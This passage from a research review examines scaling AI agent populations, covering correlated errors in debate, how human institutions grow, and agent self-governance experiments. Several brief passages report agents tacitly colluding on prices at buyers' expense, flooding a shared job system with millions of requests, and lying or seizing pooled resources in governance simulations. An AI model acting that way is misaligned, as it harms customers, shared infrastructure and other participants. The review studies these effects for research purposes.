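For debate on GSM-Hard, the fitted values were c = 0.57 and β close to 0. With β = 0, the formula gives 30/(1 + 0.57 × 29), or about 1.7, for thirty agents, and the result cannot exceed 1.75 however many agents there are. Values of c = 0.33 and β = 0.25, close to those for self-correction and noise, give about 5.9 for thirty agents. Extending that curve to 1,000 agents gives about 17, but nobody tested teams of that size. Across all models and tasks, 36 of the 44 fits had β near 0. The other eight were all for GSM-Hard without debate, and none had a β of 1 or more.

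The figures for GSM-Hard are higher because larger teams make more kinds of mistake, not because those teams had six independent judges. A word problem has one right answer and any number of wrong ones. The agents' first answers, given before they read anything, also had a β of about 0.25. Adding agents cannot change the correlation between two others that never interact, so this growth must come from how the study measured variety. When Bertalanič and Fortuna instead measured which agents were right, β was close to 0 in every condition. By that measure, teams of thirty were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.5 independent agents on all three tasks.

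Answer variety is also a poor guide to whether stronger models are less independent, because agents that are usually right will usually agree. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave less varied answers than the smaller version. Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length, gave almost no variety in teams of up to five, but it was right 87 percent of the time on MMLU-Hard by itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence because it measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. That happened more often for accurate models and for models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, after adjusting for accuracy.

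### Why debate did not help

On GSM-Hard, a single first answer was right 10 percent of the time. Teams of thirty reached 28 percent after self-correction, in which agents revised their answers without seeing their teammates', and 26 percent after debate, in which they read them. Most of the improvement therefore came from another attempt, and reading teammates' answers added nothing. The two methods were within two points of each other on the other tasks too, although debate used roughly ten times as many prompt tokens. In the follow-up experiment, revising with one teammate raised accuracy on school mathematics by 26.5 points, and revising with 29 teammates raised it by 26.6.

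Individual agents did learn from debate. In teams of ten on GSM-Hard, 8.8 percent of agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and only 0.5 percent switched from right to wrong. But an agent that adopts the most common answer does not change the result of the vote, because that answer was already winning. Debate also made wrong answers look more certain. On GPQA, debating teams of thirty were unanimous on 76 percent of questions, and nearly two thirds of those answers were wrong.

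Bertalanič and Fortuna also modelled how disagreement shrinks during debate. If each agent reads k teammates' answers in each of τ rounds, the disagreement that remains is about

(1 − ρ₀)(1 − α)^(kτ),

where ρ₀ is the correlation before the debate and α is the chance that reading one teammate's majority answer leads an agent to adopt it. Only the product kτ matters, so reading four teammates for three rounds should have the same effect as reading two for six. In teams of ten on GSM-Hard, agreement after these two schedules differed by only 0.03, although the prediction was less accurate for debates of a single round. According to the model, rearranging a debate can at best preserve the independence that the agents started with. To raise the limit, a developer has to start with agents that make different mistakes.

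### Mixing models

Teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents started with more independence. The fitted limit on effective team size rose from 1.2 to 1.9 on MMLU-Hard, from 1.7 to 2.9 on GSM-Hard and from 1.2 to 1.8 on GPQA. The measured values for thirty agents rose less, to 1.3, 2.3 and 1.3. β stayed at 0, so mixed teams also stopped gaining independence as they grew.

A simple formula explains why. In a large team divided equally among G model families, the average correlation is

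ρ_within/G + ρ_between × (1 − 1/G).

Adding families lowers the average towards ρ_between but never below it. On MMLU-Hard, agreement between agents was 0.88 within families and 0.83 between families. With ρ_between at 0.83, an unlimited number of families would be worth only about 1.2 independent agents (1/0.83).

Most of the models in these teams had 7 to 32 billion parameters, but larger models from competing companies are also correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. On three sets of 1,000 items, the nine judges were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones. The best single judge beat the panel on two sets and nearly tied with it on the third. On one set, the nine were worth only 2.7 independent judges even on items where at least 80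 percent of people agreed, so ambiguity does not explain the whole result. Some of the most similar judges came from different companies, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

People's mistakes are also correlated, but less strongly. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.08 to 0.16. If ρ stayed the same, a human panel of any size would be worth at most 6 to 12 independent annotators.

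*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, by Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), suggests that diversity can improve results more than adding agents. Two agents with different models and different personas (roles described in the prompt) averaged 67.7 percent on seven benchmarks, compared with 65.3 percent for sixteen identical agents. Different models helped more than different personas. However, the figure for identical agents was an average over three models, so using only the best of the three might have worked as well as the mixed pair.

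The follow-up by Fortuna and Bertalanič made that comparison. Their best pool of five models scored 83.2 percent, 22 points above its average member but below its best member's 86.8 percent. Mixing was more useful for numerical estimates. Five small models together had an error 26 percent below their average member's and also beat their best member, because one model's overestimates partly cancelled another's underestimates. Mixing is therefore useful when a developer does not know which model is best or can average the answers.

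### When every agent has the same idea

Agents with similar judgement also often make the same choices. In a software experiment that Anthropic described in August 2026, 30 agents started work at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a swarm to have each agent build something impressive, more than half of the agents chose either a ray tracer or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

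Such behaviour can do more damage in a larger population. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. When a whole population behaves this way, the system becomes nearly useless for everyone, including the agents, whereas a single agent doing so would only be a nuisance.

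### Facts that only one member knows

Agents running the same model can still contribute different evidence if they have different information. Anthropic tested this by giving groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that only individual members knew favoured the right one. Groups running Mythos 5, the strongest model, chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

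*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) found a similar gap across 15 models and 65 tasks. Groups scored 30.1 percent, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts. On three of the tasks, human groups scored 38.5 percent, compared with 60.4 percent for people with all the facts. With GPT-4.1, accuracy fell from 51 percent in groups of three to 2 percent in groups of seven. However, each group size had different tasks, with only five for groups of seven, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the fall.

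Accuracy here rose from 4 to 80 percent in groups of four GPT-4.1 agents when each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. These agents had something new to tell one another, whereas agents debating an exam question had all read the same question, so they could offer only another opinion from the same model.

### When similarity does no harm

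Similarity is useful when agents need a common convention. If the 30 agents had been trying to meet on one branch without talking, 18 choosing the same name would have helped, because two agents picked at random would have had at least a 35 percent chance of matching. Similar agents can also coordinate at other people's expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, and even without a private channel they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

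Independent judgement also matters less when agents divide up the work. A thousand copies of an agent can each search a different file for faults, and a shared blind spot only makes them all miss the same kinds of fault.

Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more in their behaviour than the copies in these experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all run on the same model. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave more alike than people would. A thousand agents that have each read different documents may hold far more evidence than a thousand copies with one prompt, but the group benefits only if the agents share what they have read.

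### A test with hundreds of agents

Small teams are enough to estimate ρ for identical copies that never interact, because adding more copies does not change it. ρ is uncertain for large teams whose members interact and have different information or models. To measure it, researchers could give teams of 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 agents the same questions with known answers, and calculate ρ from which agents were right. The teams would vary in whether their members use the same model and whether they have the same documents.

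A team of 300 would be worth 1.75 independent agents if ρ stayed at 0.57, but about 12 if ρ fell with team size according to c = 0.33 and β = 0.25. To be worth ten, it would need a ρ just below 0.1, which is within the range for Kohli's human annotators.

Researchers would also need to compare each team with its best member, and with a single agent that had all the documents and the same total computation as the team. A low ρ would mean that the members' judgements were largely independent, so if the team still did worse than the single agent, the problem would lie in how it combined those judgements.

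## Do human institutions keep up as communities grow?

Most experiments with AI agents have involved at most a few hundred agents and lasted hours or days. Human communities, ranging from a handful of members to many millions, have governed themselves for years or centuries. Their records show whether the numbers of rules, leaders and administrators grow as fast as membership.

### Rules on Minecraft servers

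Anyone can run a server for the video game Minecraft and let strangers play on it. The owner, called the administrator, pays the bills, has complete control by default, and has to deal with vandals and shortages of memory and bandwidth. Administrators govern largely by installing plug-ins, small programs that each implement a rule. For example, one gives players private storage that others can't steal from, and another publicly records who changed what.

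In *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, Frey and Sumner (2019) contacted 370,000 servers over two years and analysed 5,216 of them. They excluded servers that lasted less than a month, had hidden rules or were run for profit. They measured a server's size by the number of players its administrator allowed at once, which ranged from 2 to 284 with a median of 6. They measured success by the size of the core group, the players who came back at least once a week for four weeks.

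Larger servers had more rules, covering more kinds of problems. Among the 1,837 servers with a core group of more than one, each extra rule was associated with a player limit about 6 percent higher. More rules predicted a larger core group only in combination with server size, and the same was true of rules that ration the computer's resources. Larger servers also used more plug-ins that increase the administrator's power, but these did not predict a larger core group.

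Only 35 percent of administrators ever attracted a core group beyond themselves, and fewer than 5 percent had one of more than four people. Frey and Sumner argue that a server cannot keep many regular players until its resource problems are solved, so they interpret the results as evidence that rules help. They concede that a growing group may instead prompt the administrator to add rules, or that a charismatic leader may produce both the growth and the rules. The servers are only partly self-organising, because one person chooses the rules and the players' main power is to leave.

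### Leadership on wikis

Wikis, websites that their readers can edit, spread power more widely, and many people hoped that they would stay democratic as they grew. In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Robert Michels had argued the opposite about political parties. His "iron law of oligarchy" holds that as a democratic organisation grows, a small group takes control and then pursues its own interests.

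Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested this on 683 wikis hosted by the company Wikia, on subjects from television series to the city of Seattle. They started from the largest 1 percent of 76,473 wikis and dropped those with corrupted data. The rest had between 69 and 68,222 editors, with a median of 218. For each week of each wiki's history, Shaw and Hill recorded three things:

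- whether the wiki appointed a new administrator, who can delete pages and block users
- how much administrators edited the pages where the community sets its rules
- how often administrators undid the work of experienced contributors.

All three changed in the direction that Michels predicted. With the wiki's activity held constant, a tenfold increase in contributors cut the odds of a new appointment in any week by 38 percent. The other two effects are very small. The article's text gives them as 3 and 5 percent for every 1 percent of growth, but the coefficients in its regression table imply about 0.025 and 0.045 percent. At the table's rates, tenfold growth would raise administrators' share of the work on rules by about 6 percent and their reversals of experienced contributors' edits by about 11 percent. Shaw and Hill call these effects nearly flat over much of the range.

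The fall in appointments also appears only when activity is held constant. Larger wikis tend to be busier, and busier wikis appoint more administrators. By the same regression, doubling a wiki's contributors, pages, weekly editors and weekly edits together would raise its odds of appointing an administrator by about 10 percent. Growing wikis therefore keep appointing administrators, but far more slowly than they gain members.

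A community with a shrinking proportion of administrators is not necessarily an oligarchy, because ordinary members may still decide most things. *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* (Konieczny, 2009) followed the development of Wikipedia's policy on verifying facts and found many factors that prevent or slow oligarchy. *The Singularity is Not Near* (Suh, Convertino and colleagues, 2009) cites a count in which administrators made half of all Wikipedia edits in 2003 but only about a tenth in 2006. The fall is good evidence that control over the articles spread, though it doesn't show who controlled the rules.

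### Disputes and supervision on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's records also show how much of a community's effort goes into coordination. In *What makes Individual I's a Collective We*, Yoon, Yang and colleagues (2023) treated each English Wikipedia article as a community and measured its size by the number of people who had ever edited it. They fitted a scaling law to each kind of activity.

| Activity | Scaling exponent | Activity per contributor, from 10 to 1,000 contributors |
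|---|---|---|
| Edits | 1.01 | almost unchanged |
| Discussion, and reverts (undoing someone's edit) | about 1.3 | × 4 |
| Edits by administrators | about 0.9 | × 0.6 |
| Edits by bots (automated programs) | about 0.7 | × 0.25 |

Compared with the community itself, disputes therefore grow faster and supervision grows more slowly. According to the fitted formulas, contributors revert about 7 percent of edits on an article with 100 contributors and 29 percent on one with 10,000.

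Yoon and colleagues explain both trends by the way contributors form clusters. The number of clusters grows roughly as N^0.7, so the average cluster has about N^0.3 members. If any two members of a cluster can clash, each cluster has about N^0.6 possible disputes, and the article has N^0.7 × N^0.6 = N^1.3. Administrators and bots deal with clusters more than with individuals, and their combined number grows almost in proportion to the number of clusters. Contributors also learn from old disputes, so fewer new ones reach an administrator. This account fits the data, but the fit is not an independent test, because Yoon and colleagues inferred the density of disputes and the rate of learning from the exponents they wanted to explain.

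Topic and age matter as well as size. Discussion grew with an exponent of about 1.1 for articles on mathematics and everyday life, and about 1.5 for history, philosophy and religion. Older articles relied more on bots and written rules and less on argument, but articles that merely had many contributors did not show this shift.

Wikipedia's overall history also suggests that headcount is only part of the explanation. Suh and colleagues found that reverts rose from 2.9 percent of edits in 2005 to 5.8 percent in 2008. The share kept rising even after March 2007, when the number of people editing each month stopped growing at about 820,000. Suh and colleagues suspect that editors were running out of new things to write about and so competed more over existing articles.

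More discussion isn't always a sign of trouble. In a study of many wikis by Aniket Kittur and Robert Kraut, which AcaWiki's *Beyond Wikipedia* summarises, discussion seemed to become more effective at managing conflict as a wiki grew.

### Writing, money and the growth of states

Historical societies cover a much wider range of sizes. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) examined 285 polities, from villages to empires, using Seshat, a databank in which researchers code what is known about past societies. The sample covered 30 regions, from the Neolithic to just before each region industrialised. The nine measures of each polity included population, territory, levels of hierarchy, writing and money.

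These measures mostly rise together. Peter Turchin and colleagues had already shown that a single score combining all nine captures 77 percent of the variation. Shin and colleagues looked at the next most important score, which captures 6 percent. It is high when a polity's writing, texts and money are advanced for its overall level of development, and low when its territory and population are large for that level.

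On average, polities developed in three phases. They first grew mainly in scale, until they reached what Shin and colleagues call the Scale Threshold. Upper Egypt was near this threshold in about 3600 BC. Writing, records and money then developed faster than scale until polities reached an Information Threshold, which Susiana in present-day Iran was near in about 3000 BC. After that, polities again grew mainly in scale. Shin and colleagues suggest that polities could not grow much beyond a certain point until they had better ways to store and exchange information.

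The thresholds are positions on a composite score, not numbers of people, so they do not give a critical size. They are not strict requirements either, since the Inca state, which kept records on knotted cords, passed the Information Threshold with a very low score for information processing. The sample also leaves out the Maya and the Aztecs.

Part of the pattern may come from how researchers coded the data. The databank's measures suit pre-modern societies, so a polity with full writing and coinage already scores near the top for information. After that, only its size can rise much further, and this alone would look like a return to growth in scale. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that such a ceiling may explain why advanced polities look alike. They also found that an apparent division of societies into two clusters was probably an artefact, partly because the records begin at different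 stages of development in different regions. They drew their main conclusions from inspecting graphs. *Social Scale and Collective Computation*, by Kohler, Bird and Wolpert, nevertheless describes the Information Threshold as allowing "more or less unlimited growth in scale".

Missing evidence is a further problem, because small early societies left few traces. The compilers filled gaps in these nine measures with statistical estimates. In 2019, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues, who also used Seshat, reported in *Nature* that belief in moralising gods appeared only after societies had become complex. Bret Beheim and colleagues objected that the analysis had counted missing evidence of such beliefs as evidence that nobody held them, and Whitehouse's team retracted the article in 2021.

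### The cube root of a population

Large states mostly govern through assemblies. According to Inside Science, the political scientist Rein Taagepera noticed that many parliaments had about as many seats as the cube root of their country's population, and then looked for a reason. The rule he proposed predicts 100 seats for a million people and 400 for 64 million.

Taagepera (1972), in *The Size of National Assemblies*, derived the rule from the work of communicating. He assumed that an assembly is most efficient when it has as many communication channels inside it as there are in each constituency. Suppose that half of a country's 64 million people are politically active. With 400 seats, each member has 80,000 active constituents, and the members form 79,800 pairs, so the two numbers match. For a population P and S seats, the condition is roughly

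P/(2S) = S²/2,

which gives S³ = P.

The answer depends on the goal and on what is counted. The ACE Project, an online guide to elections, describes the best size as the one with the fewest channels in total. In this example, 400 seats produce 160,000 channels, while 317 seats produce only about 151,000. If each constituent is counted twice, once for listening and once for replying, the best size is again 400.

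Margaritondo, in *Size of National Assemblies*, argues that conceptual errors undermine the derivation of the cube root rule altogether. He also refitted Taagepera's original data and found that an exponent of 0.4 worked better than one third. The typical error was 209 seats with 0.4 and 250 with the cube root, so neither formula predicts the size of a particular parliament well. The US House of Representatives, for example, has 435 members, while the cube root rule predicts about 700. IPPR (2010) describes a later study by Taagepera and Matthew Shugart that used data from 105 countries, but a larger sample would not correct an error in the derivation.

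The most serious objection to using the cube-root rule to judge governance, reported in EPFL's *Physics challenges the optimal size of parliaments*, is that Taagepera's data show how large parliaments are, not how large they should be. Nobody in this debate measured whether parliaments close to the cube root of the population make better laws. If the rule is roughly right about actual sizes, each member represents more people as countries grow. A population ten times as large gets only 2.2 times as many seats, so each member represents 4.6 times as many people.

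### Managers and lawyers

Yang, Kempes and colleagues (2024), in *How much regulation do we need from genomes to society?*, tested the common belief that bureaucracy takes up a growing share of an organisation as it expands. They counted people whose main job is to coordinate or regulate others. The last column of the table shows what their exponents imply for an organisation, article or city a hundred times as large.

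| What they counted | Sample | Scaling exponent | Share of the total at 100 times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers in US federal agencies | 121 | 0.94 | × 0.76 |
| Managers in Norwegian companies | 802 | 0.91 | × 0.66 |
| Managers in US universities (bachelor's degrees and above) | 1,344 | 0.85 | × 0.50 |
| Administrators of Wikipedia articles | 6.4 million | 0.78 | × 0.36 |
| Managers in South Korean companies | 2,759 | 0.72 | × 0.28 |
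| Lawyers in US cities | 422 | 1.28 | × 3.6 |

The share of managers falls with size in every type of organisation, while the share of lawyers rises with the size of the city. Yang, Kempes and colleagues attribute the difference to structure. If anyone can come into conflict with anyone else, the number of regulators needed grows with the number of pairs of people. In one of their examples, one pair in five comes into conflict, a regulator can handle ten conflicts, and each regulator uses up half of what a worker produces. Regulation then cancels the entire benefit of working together at about 200 workers. If the organisation divides into departments and most conflicts stay within them, the number of regulators needs to grow only in proportion to the workforce.

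This model predicts an exponent of 1 for organisations with departments, but most of the measured values are clearly lower. Something else must reduce the number of managers that large organisations need, such as shared procedures that let each manager supervise more people. The variety of the work also matters, since industries with a wider mix of occupations had more managers than expected for their size. Federal agencies showed the same pattern to a lesser extent.

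The study compares organisations of different sizes at one time, so it does not show what happens as a single organisation grows. It also counts managers but not the hours that everyone else spends on forms and approvals, and a large organisation could need fewer managers because it has moved that work to other staff. A low share of managers may therefore indicate either efficiency or neglect. Yang, Kempes and colleagues interpret the same slow growth in Wikipedia's administrators as an economy of scale, while Shaw and Hill treat a similar pattern on other wikis as a step towards oligarchy.

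### Communities that never became large

All of these records share a survivorship bias. Communities that govern themselves badly tend to lose members or break up before they become large, so the large communities researchers can study are mostly ones that governed themselves well enough to grow. This can make growth look harmless or even beneficial when it is harmful.

Suppose that 1,000 communities start with ten members each, and half of them have good rules. At each stage, a community with good rules has an 80 percent chance of doubling in size, and one with bad rules has a 40 percent chance. Communities that fail to double grow no further. After five stages, about 164 communities with good rules and five with bad rules have reached 320 members. Someone who surveyed only these large communities would find that 97 percent had good rules. But no community's rules improved as it grew, and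 83 percent of the communities never reached that size.

Attrition among real communities is just as severe. About 70,000 of the Minecraft servers did not last a month. The median wiki in the full Wikia dataset had six contributors, compared with 218 in the sample that Shaw and Hill analysed. Counts of managers leave out companies that went bankrupt, and data on parliaments leave out states that collapsed. Shin and colleagues suggest that some past societies may have collapsed because their information processing lagged behind their size, but say that the Seshat dataset is still too small to test this.

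Following communities over time helps only if the sample includes the ones that fail. Shaw and Hill tracked each wiki week by week, but they chose wikis that had already become large by 2010. If entrenched leaders drive contributors away, the worst oligarchies would have stayed small and been left out, so the study would understate the problem. It would overstate the problem if strong leaders help a wiki to grow. A better study would enrol communities when they start, record their rules before they grow, and include every community that fails.

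### From people to agents that copy themselves

Survivorship is also the main reason for caution in applying these findings to AI. A human community usually has to attract members one by one, and they can leave if it is badly run, so it seldom becomes large without rules that work tolerably well. A developer can start four thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon, however badly the copies' rules work. The agents may also be unable to leave, which would remove the pressure that Frey and Sumner think keeps Minecraft administrators in check. The copies have no history of settled disputes to draw on, whereas Wikipedia articles came to rely on rules as they aged, not just because many people edited them.

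Copying also undermines institutions that count individuals or keep track of them. In a community of forty that decides by majority vote, one agent that makes 39 copies of itself controls the outcome. A ban works only if the offender cannot return under another name, and a reputation is of little use if a new copy starts with a clean record. Human communities have had to deal with false identities too, but agents can multiply far more easily than people can. Ostrom's principle of clear limits on membership would therefore matter even more among agents.

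Fast reading relaxes some human limits but does not remove them. Language-model agents can write and keep exact records from the start, so they do not face the bottleneck that Shin and colleagues describe. But if every member of an assembly must follow the exchanges between every pair of members, the load grows with the square of the assembly's size. Members who could follow a hundred times as many exchanges as people do could sit in an assembly only ten times as large. The cube-root rule for assembly size, which would give four thousand agents a council of about 16, is doubtful even for people, so there is no reason to expect a council of that size to suit the agents.

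Copies of one model may argue less than people do about what is true or fair. This could slow the growth of disputes, since Wikipedia's disputes grew more slowly on less contentious subjects. But if an agent in charge makes a mistake, its replacement will probably make the same one, so changing leaders corrects less than it would among people.

The benefit of dividing a population into units is the finding most likely to carry over to AI agents, because it does not depend on human psychology. Yang, Kempes and colleagues found the same contrast among genes. In small bacteria, where the products of most genes can mix freely, the number of genes that regulate other genes grows with an exponent of 1.65. In single-celled organisms with internal compartments, it grows roughly in proportion to the total. The comparison is loose because it includes only 11 compartmentalised organisms, and the researchers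 judged how freely each system mixes rather than measuring it. Even if the pattern holds for AI agents, there is no reason to expect the exponents for Norwegian companies to apply to them.

Wikipedia's bots are the closest thing in these records to AI agents that take part in governance. They cover more clusters of contributors than human administrators do, and their activity grows more slowly with the size of the community. When a bot that removes vandalism broke down, the number of reverts nearly doubled, according to research that Yoon and colleagues cite. Software can enforce rules in a large community, but people wrote the rules these bots enforce, and they approve each bot and can switch it off.

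## Can large agent populations build working institutions?

Unlike Wikipedia's bots, language-model agents can write rules for themselves, vote on them and punish those who break them. Researchers have tested several such systems of rules, mostly in groups of 5 to 29 agents. Far larger populations exist, including a social network with more than two million registered agents, but studies of them mostly measure what the agents post, buy or believe.

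A population can be very active without making or changing any rules. Agents may also follow a rule that designers built in or an owner wrote into their instructions, which shows obedience rather than rule-making.

### Five agents and a lake

Much of this research builds on GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Five agents (N = 5) shared a lake that started with 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chose how much to catch, and then the agents saw what everyone had caught and discussed it. The remaining fish then doubled, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons remained, the fish died out. The group could therefore catch 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent, indefinitely. Two other versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, used the same arithmetic.

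Eight of the 13 models in the main results exhausted the resource within twelve months in every run, and the best, GPT-4o, sustained it for the full period in 53.3 percent of runs. Communication reduced overuse by 21 percent, and 62 percent of the dialogue was negotiation. The resulting norms were fragile. When a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the number of runs that lasted the full twelve months fell from eight in fifteen to five, although in at least one run the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

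Agents in GovSim can make promises but cannot pass laws. Rehm added laws, which agents write as short programs, again with N = 5. The system tests each proposal on a copy of the simulated world, and an agent whose program fails gets up to two chances to fix it. Voters see a summary of the law and its immediate effects. A law that passes runs automatically in every later round and can limit catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel a member.

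When fish were plentiful, communities that could legislate avoided starvation in 75.0 percent of runs, compared with 52.5 percent for those that could talk but not legislate. Chance could plausibly explain this difference, given 40 runs per condition (p = 0.21 after correction for six comparisons). When the lake could not feed five agents, lawmaking hardly helped, with one community in forty surviving, compared with none without it.

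Agents drafted laws that could have saved part of the group, but usually voted them down. Catch limits passed 35.4 percent of the time, while laws that visibly expelled a particular agent passed 1.6 percent of the time. In a controlled test, the same expulsion law won approval 8 percent of the time when the ballot named the victim, and 55 percent when the expulsion would happen later and the ballot showed no victim. The experimenter's choice of ballot layout therefore influenced which rules the agents adopted. Larger electorates might also vote differently, because the victim holds one vote in five here but would hold one in four thousand in a population of that size.

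### Voting on a policy or copying the successful

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated a fishing village with N = 10. They did not give the agents a formula linking effort to long-run results. In each round, every agent:

1. chooses how hard to fish, and eats a fixed amount
2. looks at other villagers' efforts and earnings, and may punish one of them
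3. revises its own strategy and proposes a community policy in a sentence or two
4. votes on the proposals, and the winning text guides everyone in the next round.

To find out what sustained cooperation, the researchers switched off voting, learning from others' results, or both. Villages lasted an average of 27.1 rounds out of 50 when agents could only vote, 17.6 when they could only learn from each other, and 16.2 when they could do neither. The published averages imply about 23 rounds for villages with both, so learning from others' results seems to have shortened villages' survival somewhat when agents could also vote. A likely reason is that the villagers who earn most in the short run are often the ones who overfish. Copying high earners also spread defection in the simulations by Willis and colleagues, which had no institutions.

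Gupta and colleagues argue that this procedure suits large populations because proposing and voting take only two calls to the language model per agent per round, whereas discussion takes many. But if every agent makes a different proposal and every voter reads them all, the amount of reading grows with the square of the number of agents. Ten agents would read 100 proposals between them, and four thousand would read 16 million. A large population would need some way to shorten the ballot. It could use a nominating committee, but it would then have to decide who sits on it.

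### Reputation among twenty agents

Reputation lets agents treat a defector differently from everyone else. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu et al., 2025) tested this with 20 agents. The agents decided whom to trust, using a procedure the designers supplied. After two agents meet, each writes a short judgement of the other and scores it from −1 to 1. Each also updates its view of its own reputation and decides whether to stay connected to the other. Either may then gossip about the other to a third agent, which revises its own judgement and may cut its link.

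The table shows how often agents cooperated at the end of the runs in a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game.

| Condition (N = 20) | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

These effects are large, but they come from one small model, GPT-4o mini, and five runs per condition. Gossip added little once agents kept reputations, perhaps because twenty agents can learn about each other directly. If partners were random, an agent would meet any given agent about once every 19 rounds, compared with once every 3,999 rounds in a population of four thousand. Nearly every partner in the larger population would be a stranger, so agents would have to rely on what others said. About 90 percent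 of the gossip in one of the games was positive, which might make it a poor way to warn agents about strangers.

### Elected leaders with 8 and 20 agents

The closest thing to a direct test of size comes from Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. They ran GovSim's fishery with N = 8 and N = 20, with and without leaders. Each cycle of an elected group had four steps:

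1. Four candidates, with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive, each wrote an agenda.
2. The other members voted, and the candidate with the most votes won.
3. Every agent read the winning agenda and privately chose how much to catch.
4. The leader, who alone saw everyone's catch, reported on it, and the group discussed the result.

Other groups had a permanent leader appointed by the researchers, or no leader. Some prompts encouraged honesty in public statements, and others allowed lying. Leaders could not punish anyone or limit a catch. The table shows the share of GPT-4.1 groups that lasted all six cycles.

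| Leadership | Honest, N = 8 | Honest, N = 20 | Lying allowed, N = 8 | Lying allowed, N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected | 80% | 90% | 43% | 40% |
| Appointed | 57% | 47% | 50% | 28% |
| None | 30% | 0% | 30% | 0% |

Survival hardly changed with size under elected leaders, but without leaders it fell to zero as size increased. This is what we would expect if institutions matter more than population size. The leaderless results come from only ten runs per cell. If those runs were independent, a fall from six survivals in twenty to none in twenty would happen by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

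But the larger groups also had less fish per member. Leaderless groups of 20 caught exactly 100 units before they failed, so the lake was evidently no bigger than for groups of eight. At the average growth rate, eight agents could each sustainably take 6.25 units per cycle, but twenty could each take only 2.5. If every agent takes 5 units, eight agents leave 60, which will usually grow back to 100, while twenty agents empty the lake at once. The leaderless groups could therefore have collapsed even if size had no effect on how agents behaved. A lake of 250 units would have given each member of a group of 20 the same share as in a group of eight.

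The timing of the discussion also favoured groups with leaders. Agents fished before they first talked, so leaderless groups of 20 destroyed their lake before any discussion, while groups with leaders had already read an agenda. A posted quota might have worked as well as an election, and under honest prompts, groups with an appointed leader who valued the common good survived every run at both sizes. Elections helped mainly by letting agents reject bad candidates. Groups with a permanent competitive leader survived at most one run in ten.

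The need for a leader also depended on the model. Groups of eight Gemini 2.5 Flash agents survived 80 to 90 percent of runs without a leader, and electing one mainly increased their total catch.

In these experiments, the researchers designed the office that agents used and gave it little power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) instead describes a version of GovSim in which one agent may seize everything left in the pool. Other follow-ups are just as small. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses groups of three and five agents.

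### A town economy with a hundred agents

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated a tourist town in Nepal with 100 agents. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses and could set prices and pay wages. About 96 percent of the agents' economic actions succeeded, and the accounts balanced to the rupee.

Exchange worked, but the economy hardly adjusted to changes in demand. When tourists arrived twelve times as often, business revenue rose 4.62-fold while wages rose by a statistically insignificant 3 percent, so wages fell from 90 percent of revenue to 20 percent. Owners changed only about 0.3 percent of the 3,981 menu prices, whether demand was high or low. The researchers also gave 5,000 rupees to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still held 96.7 percent of the money about two weeks later.

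The researchers tested only one population size, so these results do not show that a hundred agents are too many to run a market. The design also made menu prices sticky, and owners used the price-setting tool only about 18 times in 28,000 actions. Workers could hardly have organised to ask for more, because a limit on simultaneous conversations blocked nearly all invitations to talk. Agents kept sending invitations despite thousands of error messages, so they had not learned to work within even this simple rule, and the town had no government that could have changed it.

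Market rules can matter as much as the traders. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) describes a deliberately small market in which only the trading rules varied. When agents bargained in pairs, prices came close to the competitive level, but many worthwhile trades never happened.

Short experiments can also miss slow changes. In the town, agents' wealth rankings barely changed over two weeks, with a correlation of 0.96 between the start and the end. In the only 26-week run, the correlation was 0.75. Agents might similarly need more time to change an institution than most experiments allow.

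### Tax votes and a planted religion

*Project Sid* (2024) describes Minecraft societies of 10 to more than 1,000 agents, but its test of collective rules used 29. Twenty-five agents paid taxes, three campaigned for or against them, and one managed elections. The agents started with a law requiring them to deposit 20 percent of their goods in a community chest. They gave feedback, the election manager turned it into amendments, and the agents voted halfway through a 20-minute run.

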